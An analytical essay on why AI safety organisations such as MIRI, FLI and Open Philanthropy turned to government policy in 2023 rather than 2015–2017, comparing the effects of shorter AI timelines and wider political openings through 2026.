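The European Union was the main exception to the pattern of executive action. In December 2023, its legislators reached a deal on the AI Act, which sets binding rules for companies. But the European Commission had proposed the act in April 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, so the events of 2023 mainly changed an existing proposal.

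Governments in 2015–2017 did nothing comparable about advanced AI. The periods therefore differ much more clearly in what governments did about catastrophic risk than in how often legislators said "artificial intelligence".

### Money and staff

The safety organisations of 2015 had too little money and staff to run much of a campaign. GiveWell reported that MIRI and FHI each had only about $1 million a year. FLI relied on volunteers, and Open Philanthropy noted that it ran its first grant competition in 2015 without a public relations professional, despite the press attention.

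Musk's $10 million gift was large by these standards, but his terms limited how fast FLI could spend it. FLI planned to award about $6 million in the first round, at $2 million a year for three years. Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000. FLI chose 37 projects from nearly 300 applicants, so the average grant was a little under $200,000. The policy grants went to scholars rather than lobbyists. One paid for a new research centre on AI policy at Oxford and Cambridge, and another for Heather Roff's work on keeping weapons under human control.

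The applicants had asked for nearly $100 million in total, about fourteen times what was available. But Open Philanthropy found fewer very strong proposals than FLI's reviewers had led it to expect, and it thought its own grant was enough to fund all of the best ones. The field was short of strong research proposals as well as money. Money for lobbying would therefore not necessarily have come at the expense of good research, and an organisation that wanted to hire a lobbyist in 2015 could perhaps have found a donor.

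By 2023 much more money was available, and some of it paid for work in government. Open Philanthropy's founding grant to CSET, the Georgetown think tank, was $55 million over five years. That is about $11 million a year, more than twice what MIRI, FHI and FLI's grant competition together had in 2015. Open Philanthropy was also paying for fellowships that placed AI specialists in congressional offices and federal agencies.

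FLI changed the most. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave it tokens worth about $665 million on paper. Their price was volatile, so FLI probably received less when it sold them, but even a tenth of that sum would have been several times Musk's gift. By 2023 FLI employed policy staff in the United States and Europe.

Growth was uneven, however. In 2023, two of the four organisations had far more money for policy work. MIRI had moderately more, and was spending several million dollars a year, a few times its 2015 budget. FHI was in decline because in 2020 Oxford's philosophy faculty had stopped it from hiring or raising money, and it closed in April 2024. These figures mix income, spending and multi-year grants, so they support only a rough claim that the field's resources had grown more than tenfold.

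The large gifts to CSET and FLI both came before ChatGPT. The safety organisations could already afford a policy campaign in 2021, when Congress was discussing AI far more than it had in 2016. They waited until 2023 to start one, which suggests that neither money nor general interest in AI was enough.

### Was 2015–2017 a smaller version of 2023?

There is a reasonable case that 2015–2017 was a smaller version of 2023. In both periods famous people gave warnings, the White House consulted experts, members of Congress proposed an advisory body, and Congress passed almost nothing. Nearly every count of attention was lower in the earlier period, but none was zero. On this view, the safety organisations had a small opportunity in 2016 and chose not to take it.

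That description fits research and advice well, because officials wanted both, but it fits binding rules much less well. Nobody in Congress proposed restricting advanced AI in 2015–2017. The public was worried, but nobody had organised that worry, and people knew too little about AI to demand restrictions. The officials who took the most interest had decided that the danger was too distant to affect policy.

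Advocates help to create demand, so there might have been more than a handful of AI bills if MIRI and FLI had spent 2016 visiting congressional offices. The lack of bills alone can't rule this out, but the later record gives some idea of how far they could have got. Congress did create an AI advisory committee about three years after Cantwell proposed one, so a determined campaign might have won it sooner. But Congress still had not created a regulator for advanced AI by the end of 2023, when advocates had far more money, a worried public and a sympathetic president. They would have had very little chance of getting one in 2017.

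## What organisations active in both periods said about 2023

In 2016 MIRI advised the White House against broad regulation of AI. By the end of 2023 it wanted the world's major governments to agree to stop building smarter-than-human AI. Few organisations changed their position so much, and MIRI explained its reasons at length, so its account is the most useful testimony about the policy turn.

### MIRI's reasons for turning to policy

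In its January 2024 strategy update, MIRI set out policy, communications and research as its three objectives and expected the first two to take priority. Its policy goal was an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understood such systems far better and could keep them away from malicious or careless users. Failing that, it wanted governments to build an "off switch", the legal and technical ability to shut down a dangerous project or the whole field if they later decided to. As a tax-exempt charity, MIRI can do only limited lobbying, so it also worked with groups that were freer to campaign.

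Until shortly before, MIRI had put much more hope in a technical solution, because such an agreement would obviously be hard to reach and enforce. It said it changed its mind because its hope "in anyone finding technical solutions in time" had declined, and the "moderate success" of its communications had made it more hopeful about persuading people.

MIRI began to lose hope in research well before 2023. In December 2020 Nate Soares wrote that the research programme it began in 2017 "has, at this point, largely failed". MIRI spent the next two years looking for better plans, while continuing some small-scale research and writing up its views. Yudkowsky called the situation "incredibly grim" in late 2021. MIRI had changed strategy several times before. Its founders set it up in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, and it turned to the dangers around 2003, to community-building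 around 2006 and to mathematical research in 2013. A new strategy was therefore likely after 2020, but MIRI chose policy only after seeing how people reacted in 2023, which suggests that the reaction determined the timing.

The meaning of "in time" also depends on when an organisation expects advanced AI. MIRI mostly blamed the research itself, which it thought had made little progress and often avoided the hardest problems. But slow progress is a reason to turn to governments only if time is short. An organisation that expected advanced AI in 2090 could start another research programme if the first one failed.

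MIRI then listed three developments of 2023 that had moved it towards policymakers and the public:

1. Some of MIRI's staff had not expected models as good as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. MIRI "already had short timelines", but the launches made some of them think that dangerous AI might need few new algorithms, or none.
2. The public and policymakers were more receptive than MIRI had expected. Yudkowsky's February interview on the podcast *Bankless* went over better than it had hoped, and his March article in *Time* was the magazine's most visited page for a week.
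3. The Overton window had moved, including among machine learning researchers. MIRI thought that public statements by Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most respected people in the field, had been pivotal.

MIRI listed better models first, but qualified that item the most. The other two items are about how people responded, as is its main example, one of Schumer's Senate forums. Schumer opened the forum by asking participants for their "p(doom)", their probability that AI would lead to a doomsday scenario, while senators and their staff took notes. At the start of the year, MIRI would not have predicted that much interest.

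MIRI's own account of its turn fits the opportunity explanation better than the timeline explanation. But MIRI's timelines were already short, so we can't tell from its example how an organisation that expected to have decades would have responded to the same opportunity. MIRI added in a footnote that advanced AI "no longer" seemed likely to be 30 or more years away, which implies that it had once thought such a long wait more likely, but it didn't say when its view changed.

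MIRI also cited the one-sentence statement published in May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco non-profit. Its signatories agreed that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. They included the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, which Dario Amodei had co-founded. The statement was much blunter than FLI's 2015 letter but, like the Asilomar principles, did not commit its signatories to any particular law.

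MIRI called efforts to get governments to agree to a halt "very unlikely to save us", but chose them because every other plan it knew of looked worse. Even if policymakers refused at first, it hoped to have proposals ready for them to take up after a disaster short of extinction. Kingdon's successful advocates worked the same way. But this reasoning would have supported policy work just as well in 2016, so it does not explain why MIRI changed.

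### Disagreement about MIRI's new strategy

Lisa Thiergart, a member of MIRI's staff, dissented in a note to the update. She agreed that MIRI could help push for effective regulation in the short term, but thought research was its greater strength in the medium and long term. She expected more from persuading decision-makers at AI laboratories and building agreement among academics than from hoping for substantial regulation within one to three years. She also wanted MIRI to work out how regulators could measure safety.

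Thiergart disagreed about the size of the opportunity and what MIRI did well, not about when advanced AI would arrive. MIRI partly moved towards her position. In its May 2024 communications strategy, it named "technical governance research" as a priority alongside policy and communications.

Some readers thought MIRI had given up on technical work too early. One commenter estimated that only 10 to 20 people had ever tried an original approach to alignment, and thought the field might advance as suddenly as physics did when Einstein's special relativity made the ether, the supposed carrier of light, unnecessary after decades of searching for it. Another thought MIRI had once been too confident that it could solve the problem quickly and was now too confident that nobody could. This critic still put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI at about 50%, and considered that more than enough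 to justify a pause.

A commenter who wrote as part of MIRI replied that, without the premise that nobody would solve alignment in time, they would be "much less gung-ho about government intervention". On this view, MIRI wanted government action because research had failed, and the public's receptiveness only made that action seem possible.

### FLI's request for a moratorium

The Future of Life Institute's 2015 letter recommended "expanded research" and made no requests of governments. The institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, released in late March 2023, called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause had to be public and verifiable, and if the laboratories did not agree to it quickly, governments should "institute a moratorium".

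FLI also wanted policymakers to create dedicated AI regulators, track highly capable systems and large concentrations of computing power, support independent auditing, and settle who is liable when AI causes harm. Public funding for technical safety research, the kind of work the 2015 letter was about, was now one of many proposals.

Several people signed both letters, including Musk, Russell, Bengio, Soares and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. All three founders of DeepMind signed in 2015, but none is on FLI's list of prominent signatories for 2023. Hassabis signed the CAIS statement two months later. A pause would have stopped DeepMind's most advanced work, while the statement and the 2015 letter required nothing of the company.

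The Future of Life Institute (FLI) justified the pause by pointing to existing systems, which were "becoming human-competitive at general tasks", and to an "out-of-control race" between laboratories. Its open letter gave no date for more advanced AI. Two days after releasing the letter, FLI added in its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that it assumed artificial general intelligence was possible "and sooner than many expected", and that it hoped the letter would "help channel the political will" for new rules.

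FLI therefore supported both explanations in the same document, without ranking them or comparing its position with the one it held in 2015. The phrase "sooner than many expected" is also vague about whose expectations had changed. FLI may have thought for years that most people's timelines were too long.

FLI had already been working on policy for some time. In the same answers it listed its support for the EU's AI Act, for arms control on autonomous weapons and for an AI risk management framework from NIST, the American standards agency. NIST published the framework less than two months after ChatGPT was released, so FLI had probably begun at least some of this work before the release. In March 2023 it publicly demanded for the first time that the most advanced AI development stop.

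FLI's requests kept getting more specific, and then more severe. In October 2023 it joined Encode Justice, a youth group, in a letter calling for three specific American policies. In 2025 it hosted a call to prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and the public strongly supported it. More than 134,000 people have signed, about twelve times as many as signed the 2015 letter, though the demand is far greater.

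### Open Philanthropy and the Oxford researchers

In 2016, Karnofsky feared that regulation would come too soon. Open Philanthropy's clearest change came in April 2023, when Luke Muehlhauser, who had led MIRI in 2015 and now worked on AI policy at Open Philanthropy, published twelve tentative ideas for American policy. He suggested requiring developers to have a licence to build the most advanced models, having the government track advanced chips, and giving it a way to shut down large computing clusters quickly.

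Muehlhauser explained briefly that about two years earlier he had found it difficult to know which policy goals would clearly help, and that much had changed since. His explanation is closest to the readiness problem Flynn described in 2017, when nobody knew which law to ask for. It leaves open whether better research, better models or a more interested government had made the difference.

The two positions may also be less opposed than they look. Karnofsky objected to regulating the AI of 2016, and Muehlhauser's licence would have applied only to the most advanced models. Someone who held Karnofsky's view in 2016 could have supported the licence in 2023 without admitting a mistake, because AI systems had become more capable.

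The list hardly counts as an official reversal, because in an October 2024 guide to its staff's writings, Open Philanthropy denied having any "institutional view" on AI and noted that its staff and grantees often disagreed. The guide has a section on timelines but none on regulation. Open Philanthropy also observed that many experts expected transformative AI earlier than before, and that interest in its own work had risen as AI progressed. It did not connect either change to a decision to support regulation.

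The governance researchers who had started at FHI also had a proposal by then. Their centre had become independent of Oxford in 2021. In July 2023 one of its researchers, Markus Anderljung, and a large group of co-authors that included Brundage wrote a paper on regulating the most capable models. They proposed safety standards, a duty to register and report to the government, and possibly licences. They argued that dangerous abilities can appear in a model unexpectedly and that a model is hard to control once copies of it have spread, neither of which requires a forecast of when superintelligence will arrive.

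Brundage had co-written a proposal for a federal AI commission in 2016, so this was less of a change for him than for Open Philanthropy or MIRI. His case suggests that some of the policy turn came from people who had long wanted government action and now had far more colleagues who agreed.

### Why the community had not prepared

In mid-2023 a LessWrong user called Ras1513 asked *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared for this moment?* (2023). AI risk had suddenly become a public issue, and people on the forum were only then discussing how to explain it. Ras1513 wondered why they hadn't spent the previous 10 or 15 years writing accessible material, training speakers and finding allies in politics, and suggested that in twenty years they could have trained a generation of people for key government posts, as the Federalist Society, an American network of conservative lawyers, had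 done for the courts.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs CAIS, answered that he had prepared. He wrote that by 2022 he expected "a huge flood of interest", partly because he thought language models would soon do well enough on MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects that he had helped create, for Google to see them as a threat to its search engine. He had also noticed well-connected guests becoming much more anxious about AI at a rich person's party before the release of ChatGPT.

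Hendrycks therefore did much less technical work in 2022 and wrote more for other audiences. He helped run a competition for short arguments about AI risk, wrote a guide for machine learning researchers on analysing extreme risks, and began a textbook and an overview of catastrophic risks. He finished a paper on how natural selection might favour AI over people, then held it back for months so it would come out after GPT-4.

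Hendrycks was writing after his prediction had come true, when it is easy to remember having been confident. But the competition took place in 2022, and FLI's pause letter cites the guide with that year's date, so he had clearly started before the surge. CAIS dates only from 2022, so it is not an example of an organisation that changed its mind between the two periods. His case does show that someone could turn to outreach because he expected an opportunity that had not yet arrived. He based that expectation partly on the progress of the models, so his case is hard to assign to either explanation.

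Other people in the discussion mostly blamed a shortage of staff. One listed what a few well-known members of the community had been doing, such as Jason Matheny's work on the 2016 federal research plan and then at CSET, and asked whether any of them could have done better. A former FHI employee recalled that around 2019, researchers there foresaw a damaging quarrel between people who worried about advanced AI and people who studied the ethics of existing systems. They had practical ideas for preventing it, such as having each group attend the other's conferences, but nobody had the time. FHI had dozens of topics that each deserved a whole organisation, and could give each one about a fifth of a junior researcher's time.

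This shortage was real, but according to two of the replies, distrust of the public had more to do with how the organisations used the people they had. A volunteer organiser wrote that the community's thinkers had "very little faith in the wider info-sphere" and sometimes discouraged others from broad outreach. Another person recalled that people around MIRI and LessWrong had resisted anything like mass marketing, perhaps because they feared that a mass movement would bring in people who could not argue carefully. Some users objected even to the 2022 writing competition because it seemed too much like advocacy.

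Other replies concerned how people had expected AI to be developed. Some had pictured a project in a basement, as Yudkowsky did in 2011, so policy work had seemed pointless. One writer, who had begun a popular book on AI safety in June 2022, thought that people had not paid for such books because they underestimated how soon advanced AI might come, although a donor could have funded five or ten of them for about $1 million.

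Several people warned against judging with hindsight, because in 2019 the community could have prepared for many possible futures, and a detailed campaign plan might have gone out of date every couple of years. One researcher at an AI company had expected the subject to become mainstream gradually, with requests to governments growing stronger as more people were persuaded. If he had foreseen how suddenly it would happen, he would have wanted more "huge asks" ready. This is a good defence of the failure to predict ChatGPT, but a weaker defence of having no proposals at all.

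One commenter rejected the premise, pointing out that leading researchers had signed the CAIS statement, newspapers were often sympathetic and the British government was paying for safety research. The commenter credited all of this to twenty years of groundwork. Someone who worked in Washington added that most of the AI policy people they knew there had started before 2022, in ordinary think-tank and government jobs, and had supported limits on China's access to advanced chips. These people seemed to put the chance of extinction between 0.5% and 10%, compared with 30% or more on LessWrong, and so cared more about policies that would also be useful if there was no catastrophe. If this is typical, the policy turn of 2023 looked more abrupt on LessWrong than in Washington.

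### How far to trust these accounts

People were more receptive than MIRI expected, perhaps because the public had changed or perhaps because MIRI had been wrong about it. Yudkowsky's *Time* article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, gives some support to the second explanation. Friends had told him that people outside the industry, on first hearing of the danger, tended to reply "maybe we should not build AGI, then". This gave him "a tiny flash of hope", because it was saner than anything he had heard in 20 years of trying to persuade people inside the industry. He had learned little about the general public in those years. Monmouth's 2015 poll had already found widespread worry, so he might have heard a similar response from the public years earlier if he had looked for it.

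Organisations also choose which reasons to publish. MIRI wrote in its communications strategy that many people at other organisations agreed with it in private but gave "the watered-down version of the message" in public. If so, public statements from 2023 may leave out the short timelines or the fear of extinction that motivated the people who made them. MIRI presented itself as the exception, which is plausible given how unpopular some of its demands were. But it was also recruiting staff and planning its first fundraiser in five years, and an account that combined urgency with new hope would appeal to donors.

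Six months after the pause letter, Tegmark told The Guardian (2023) that he had not expected it to stop companies from working on more powerful models. FLI may have wanted a pause and still valued the letter mainly for the debate it would start. Hendrycks also chose his words carefully, and mentioned that his natural selection argument "polls much better" than stories about a treacherous turn.

People's memories of the earlier period can also be unreliable, as the comments on *What just happened?*, a 2026 retrospective on LessWrong, show. One commenter claimed that in 2016 MIRI still planned to build a self-improving AI with a small team. Asked for a source, the commenter cited a plan from about 2013, the lack of any clear retraction and a conversation with a former employee some time after 2016. Someone else objected that Yudkowsky had said in an interview, "I did my crying in 2015", and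 took this to mean that he had given up hope by then.

If that reading is correct, MIRI's founder lost hope eight years before the policy turn. Soares announced the failure of the research programme in 2020, and in 2024 MIRI was still describing a recent decline in hope. All three accounts may be true, since a person can lose hope gradually. But Soares's is the most reliable, because he wrote it at the time, before he knew that MIRI would turn to policy.

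ChatGPT and GPT-4 gave people a reason to expect advanced AI sooner, and at the same time made politicians and the public pay attention. Better records would still not separate these two effects. A MIRI researcher who saw GPT-4 in March 2023 was reading about the pause letter two weeks later. That researcher could honestly name either the prospect of earlier advanced AI or the new public attention as the reason for turning to policy, but had not experienced one without the other.

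## What the comparison can show about the role of timelines

Safety organisations faced both shorter timelines and new public attention in 2023, so separating the two effects requires evidence from other years. Timelines were only one of at least six things that changed between 2017 and 2023, which limits what a comparison with 2015–2017 can show about their effect.

### Mill's method of difference

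The English philosopher John Stuart Mill set out the reasoning behind such comparisons in *A System of Logic* (1843). His "method of difference" compares two cases that are alike in every respect except one. If an outcome occurs in only one of them, that difference is the cause of the outcome, or an indispensable part of the cause.

Teaching notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe two roommates who eat the same meal, except that only one has coleslaw. That roommate becomes ill and the other doesn't, so the school nurse blames the coleslaw. If the sick roommate had also eaten oysters and slept badly, there would have been three possible causes and no way to choose between them.

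For the policy turn of 2023 there are at least six:

- **Timelines.** Both AI researchers and Open Philanthropy's main forecaster expected advanced AI sooner than before.
- **Public demand.** More Americans worried about AI, and far more of them had heard about it.
- **Visible products.** In 2017 the most famous AI system played Go. By 2023 anyone with an internet connection could talk to ChatGPT.
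- **Available proposals.** FHI's researchers had not known which law to ask for. Some of their successors now proposed registration, safety standards and possibly licences.
- **Staff and money.** The field's resources had grown more than tenfold.
- **Hope in technical solutions.** MIRI had given up on its main research programme.

Several of these factors could have produced a policy turn without any change in timelines or politics. An organisation that has lost faith in its research, received a large donation and finished drafting a bill has good reasons to hire a lobbyist, even if it still expects advanced AI in 2060.

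In *Small N's and big conclusions*, the sociologist Stanley Lieberson lists four assumptions that researchers must make when they use Mill's methods on a few cases: the cause always produces its effect, the measurements contain no errors, there is only one cause, and causes do not interact. None of these assumptions is safe here. In 2016 Musk thought that general AI might be two or three years away, and he put most of his effort into a laboratory, so a short timeline does not always lead to lobbying. Nobody polled the safety organisations in both periods, so their timelines are partly guesswork. There are six possible causes, and some of them probably affect one another.

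Mill thought his experimental methods were unsuited to politics and history, in which, he wrote, "Plurality of Causes exists in almost boundless excess".

The political scientist Jasjeet Sekhon, in *Quality Meets Quantity* (2004), recommends comparing probabilities instead, by asking how much more likely the outcome is when the supposed cause is present. One exception then no longer rules the cause out. He adds that these probabilities are useful only if we can learn about a counterfactual from them. Here, the counterfactual is what the same organisations would have done in 2016 if they had expected advanced AI much sooner, which we can't observe. But with probabilities we can at least say how far the lack of a policy turn in 2015–2017 should change anyone's mind.

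### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose the chance of no policy turn in 2015–2017 was 90% if the timeline explanation is right, because the organisations thought they had plenty of time.

If the opportunity explanation is right, the chance of no policy turn depends on how large the political opening was. Organisations that were only waiting for governments to listen would probably have used a full-sized opening, so suppose the chance was 10% in that case. Few would have acted on a small one, so suppose the chance was then 80%.

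Nobody knows for certain which kind of opening it was. For someone who gives a 20% chance to a full-sized one, the overall chance of no policy turn under the opportunity explanation is 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.66. Dividing 0.9 by 0.66 gives about 1.4, so the evidence favours the timeline explanation by about 1.4 to 1. The table repeats the calculation for other views of the opening.

| Chance that the opening was full-sized | Chance of no policy turn if opportunity explains it | Evidence for the timeline explanation |
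|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 1.1 to 1 |
| 20% | 0.66 | 1.4 to 1 |
| 50% | 0.45 | 2 to 1 |
| 80% | 0.24 | 3.8 to 1 |
| 100% | 0.10 | 9 to 1 |

A reader who initially thought the two explanations equally likely would end up 58% confident in the timeline explanation at 1.4 to 1, and 79% confident at 3.8 to 1. Two people who agree about everything the safety organisations did and believed can therefore reach quite different conclusions because they disagree about Washington.

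The record points to the upper rows of the table, since officials and legislators in 2015–2017 were fairly open to funding a research grant but only slightly open to passing a law.

Even a ratio of 1.4 to 1 may be too high. In 2016, Open Philanthropy gave transformative AI at least a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years and called that urgent, so it is less clear that its timeline would have kept it out of politics. If the 90% figure drops to 70%, the ratio for a 20% chance of a full-sized opening is only 1.06 to 1, which is almost no evidence.

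A third possible explanation is that organisations had no proposals and few staff, and so would have stayed out of lobbying whatever their timelines. If that unreadiness also made a policy turn only 10% likely, the comparison can't distinguish it from long timelines, however large the opportunity was. Comparing more periods might help, provided that timelines and opportunity did not always change together.

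### Shorter timelines without a wide opening, 2018–2022

The years before ChatGPT come closest to testing whether shorter timelines alone are enough to draw policymakers' attention to AI risk. Between 2020 and August 2022, Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy came to expect transformative AI much sooner. Congress discussed AI more often during that period but showed little interest in catastrophic risk.

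If a shorter timeline were enough to make the organisations campaign, they should have started in the United States without waiting for the public, but most did not. Open Philanthropy paid for a think tank, and Dan Hendrycks began writing for wider audiences in 2022, but none of the main safety organisations campaigned for a federal law on advanced AI. MIRI's history is also evidence against lost hope in research as the single cause, because MIRI announced in 2020 that its research programme had failed but did not turn to policy for about three years.

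The test is weaker than it seems, though, because timelines shifted so late. An organisation that changed its mind in the summer of 2022 would have needed months to hire people and settle on proposals, so its policy work might well have become visible only in 2023. With that delay, the two explanations predict nearly the same date for the policy turn.

Europe provides slight evidence that opportunity mattered. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and FLI supported rules for advanced systems in it. FLI's policy work went first to a place where legislators were already drafting a law. However, FLI had just received its very large gift, so the money could also explain this work.

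### Short timelines and an unreceptive Washington in 2025

The opposite test came in 2025, when the federal government lost interest while forecast timelines stayed short. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order in January. The international summits that began as the "AI Safety Summit" continued in Paris as the "AI Action Summit", where Vice President JD Vance said, "I'm not here to talk about AI safety." Whittlestone's *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested* uses the name change to illustrate how dramatically political interest in AI safety had risen and fallen.

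Anton Leicht's *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This* explains why the methods of 2023 stopped working. In 2023 politicians knew they didn't understand AI, so they welcomed experts who could explain it, and those experts could also warn them about its risks. Leicht's main example is Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, who met repeatedly with prominent safety advocates before Britain founded its AI Safety Institute and hosted the first AI safety summit. By 2025 politicians thought they understood AI, and many Republicans associated safety with Biden. Safety rules still polled well, but voters did not consider AI safety a priority, so politicians lost little by ignoring it.

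If opportunity was the main reason for the policy turn, the organisations should have drifted back towards research once policymakers in Washington stopped listening. If short timelines were the main reason, they should have continued their policy work, perhaps with different tactics, and on the whole they did. That year FLI hosted its call to prohibit superintelligence, which was far more ambitious than anything it had demanded in 2015.

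The advice people gave one another supports the same conclusion. Whittlestone, who advises a British think tank on AI policy, suggested that while governments weren't interested, people could make better arguments to officials and the public, find measures that also serve other political goals (such as preparing for an AI-enabled attack on power or water supplies), and draft regulation for when interest returns. Leicht wanted advocates to save their political capital and avoid easy victories in state legislatures that might create new enemies. Neither proposed leaving politics alone and returning to technical research, which is roughly what most safety organisations did in 2017, when officials were uninterested.

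This is probably the best evidence for the timeline explanation outside 2023, but it has two weaknesses. First, an organisation that has hired policy staff and promised donors results will tend to keep lobbying for a while even if its original reason has gone. Second, the opportunity to pass legislation had partly moved from Congress to the states, so an advocate who gave up on Congress could still lobby the legislatures in New York or California. New York, for example, adopted the RAISE Act, which requires AI companies to report safety incidents and publish information about their safeguards.

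### The return of political interest in 2026

In June 2026 the federal government halted the launch of Fable, a model from Anthropic, because of cybersecurity concerns, according to a *Financial Times* report summarised in PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026). The administration disliked regulation, yet it took a step that no American government had taken against an advanced AI model in 2015–2017 or in 2023.

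The heads of AI laboratories were also giving alarming warnings in public. In *Overton window shift amnesia*, Elmore describes how David Sacks, the White House's former adviser on AI, reacted. In 2025 Sacks said that the government should "let the private sector cook", but a year later he endorsed a newspaper article arguing that AI development should stop at once if the warnings of chief executives such as Dario Amodei were true.

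The government responded mainly with voluntary measures. On 29 September, President Trump announced an accord with the largest AI companies alongside an executive order. Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them, Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. Basu (2026) summarised the terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Days later, Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vance and the Treasury secretary as members, according to Carter (2026) in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*.

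The accord now has deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that, after a meeting on 3 December, the White House said the companies had agreed to hire an external auditor for model safety by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. The federal government did not respond when Musk asked for a regulator in 2017, but laboratory heads in 2026 got at least a promise of auditors. Their warnings probably contributed to the accord, as did a series of AI-enabled hacks and an approaching election. The order of events therefore doesn't show how much the warnings mattered.

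Voters mattered more in 2026 than in any earlier period. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow 2026) gives anger about data centres some of the credit in key races. In an NBC exit poll cited in *The AI Factions* (Gage 2026), 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice, and two-thirds thought AI would do society more harm than good. In a 2023 Monmouth poll, about two in five thought so, although the questions and samples differed.

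These results are limited evidence of support for rules against extinction. Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) points out that the ballot measures on AI were about data centres, and that 21 of those that passed were in Ohio. Some of them only changed zoning or approval procedures. A voter who opposes a nearby data centre may have no opinion on whether a superintelligence would resist interruption. Still, politicians who fear such voters have a reason to listen to anyone with a plan for restraining AI companies. No member of Congress had that reason in 2016.

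Congress also had proposals to consider this time. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists several, including the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, which would require safety assessments, independent audits and incident reports. The act would also let the commerce secretary suspend work on a model that posed "an imminent catastrophic risk", which is close to the power to halt development that Musk wanted a regulator to have. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go further and pause advanced AI until the government has set up a new agency to protect the public.

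None of these bills is certain to pass. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 1 December one sponsor was rewriting the FRONTIER Act and might advance it without her Republican co-author. The incoming Democrats have 56 Senate seats, but most laws need 60 votes there, and Trump can veto what they pass. Meanwhile, more than two dozen House members have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus.

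Political spending by supporters of regulation was larger than in any earlier period. Public First, a group funded partly by Anthropic and Amodei, says it spent more than $63 million on the midterms, and 10 of its 17 candidates for Congress won (NDTV Profit, *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, 2026). Gage, using election filings up to 6 November, gives a lower total of $44.4 million for all the safety and populist groups. The filings probably omit some of what Public First counts, but even the lower figure is far more than the safety organisations could have afforded in 2016.

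Their opponents spent heavily too. Leading the Future, a group backed by the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, spent at least $54 million on candidates it hoped would regulate lightly. These donors presumably entered politics because legislation had begun to look likely, since fear of catastrophe can't explain their involvement. WUWM's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress — before Congress reshapes AI* (2026) described broad agreement between the parties in June that Congress needed to set more rules, although federal bills had stalled. The opponents' spending is therefore good evidence that legislation was a real possibility. Nobody spent comparable sums to prevent AI laws in 2015–2017.

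### The missing combination

The table compares the five periods. The judgements about the size of each opening are rough and concern American federal rules on advanced AI unless otherwise noted.

| Period | Safety organisations' timelines | Political opening | Policy effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–2017 | Fairly long, though some saw at least a 10% chance within 20 years | Small; officials wanted research and advice | Little, apart from FLI's campaign on autonomous weapons |
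| 2018–2022 | Shorter, mainly towards the end | Small in Washington; larger in the European Union | Think tanks and training, with some work on European law |
| 2023–2024 | Short | Wide for presidents and ministers, narrower in Congress | The policy turn |
| 2025 | Short | Small in Washington; larger in some states | Continued, with more caution about tactics |
| 2026 | Short | Wide again, with voluntary measures so far | The largest yet, including election spending |

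Timelines can be long or short and the opening wide or small, which makes four combinations. Three have occurred. The fourth, a wide opening at a time when safety organisations expected to have decades, would best separate the two explanations. A policy turn under those conditions would show that opportunity was enough, and inaction would suggest that short timelines were necessary.

The opening for binding rules in 2015–2017 was too small for the period to be that missing case, though people often treat it that way because a president discussed superintelligence in a magazine and Musk warned a room full of governors. A few individuals come closer. Altman called for a regulator in 2015 despite his long timeline, and Brundage and Bryson proposed a federal commission in 2016 without claiming that advanced AI was near. But writing a proposal takes little effort, so these examples don't show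 what MIRI or Open Philanthropy would have done.

### How timelines shape opportunity

The comparison would be easier if timelines and political openings varied independently. There are at least three reasons to think they don't.

The opportunity to influence policy in 2016 was small partly because officials expected general AI to be far off. If they had expected it within ten years, they might have asked for draft regulations instead of research directions, and MIRI would have faced a different choice even if its own beliefs had stayed the same.

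New models can also change forecasts and politics at the same time, as ChatGPT and GPT-4 did in 2023. In 2026, AI-enabled hacks similarly gave security officials a reason to act and everyone else a reason to think powerful AI had arrived.

Finally, people with short timelines may create the opening themselves. Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, recalls that when she started organising, safety experts in Berkeley told her that a pause was nearly impossible, technically and politically. They accepted that it did well in polls but thought few voters cared much about it. By June 2026 she could point to Mitt Romney, a former Republican presidential candidate, describing extinction risk from AI as the country's most urgent priority. She argues that once a position becomes normal, people forget how unthinkable it used to be, and so underestimate what campaigning can achieve.

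Elmore is right that the experts underestimated how quickly the subject would become respectable. It is harder to tell how much of the change was due to campaigners. AI improved enormously over the same three years, and a public that was using it every day might have become frightened without any campaigning. Sunak's meetings with safety advocates are a more convincing example of influence, because a few conversations came before two specific decisions. Even so, he probably wouldn't have wanted them if ChatGPT had never appeared.

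The term "timeline explanation" is therefore slightly misleading. As defined here, it concerns what safety organisations believed. But suppose GPT-4 convinced ministers that advanced AI was close, the ministers then invited proposals, and the invitation drew safety organisations into policy. The opportunity explanation would be correct, but the underlying cause would still be a shorter timeline, held by ministers rather than by safety organisations.

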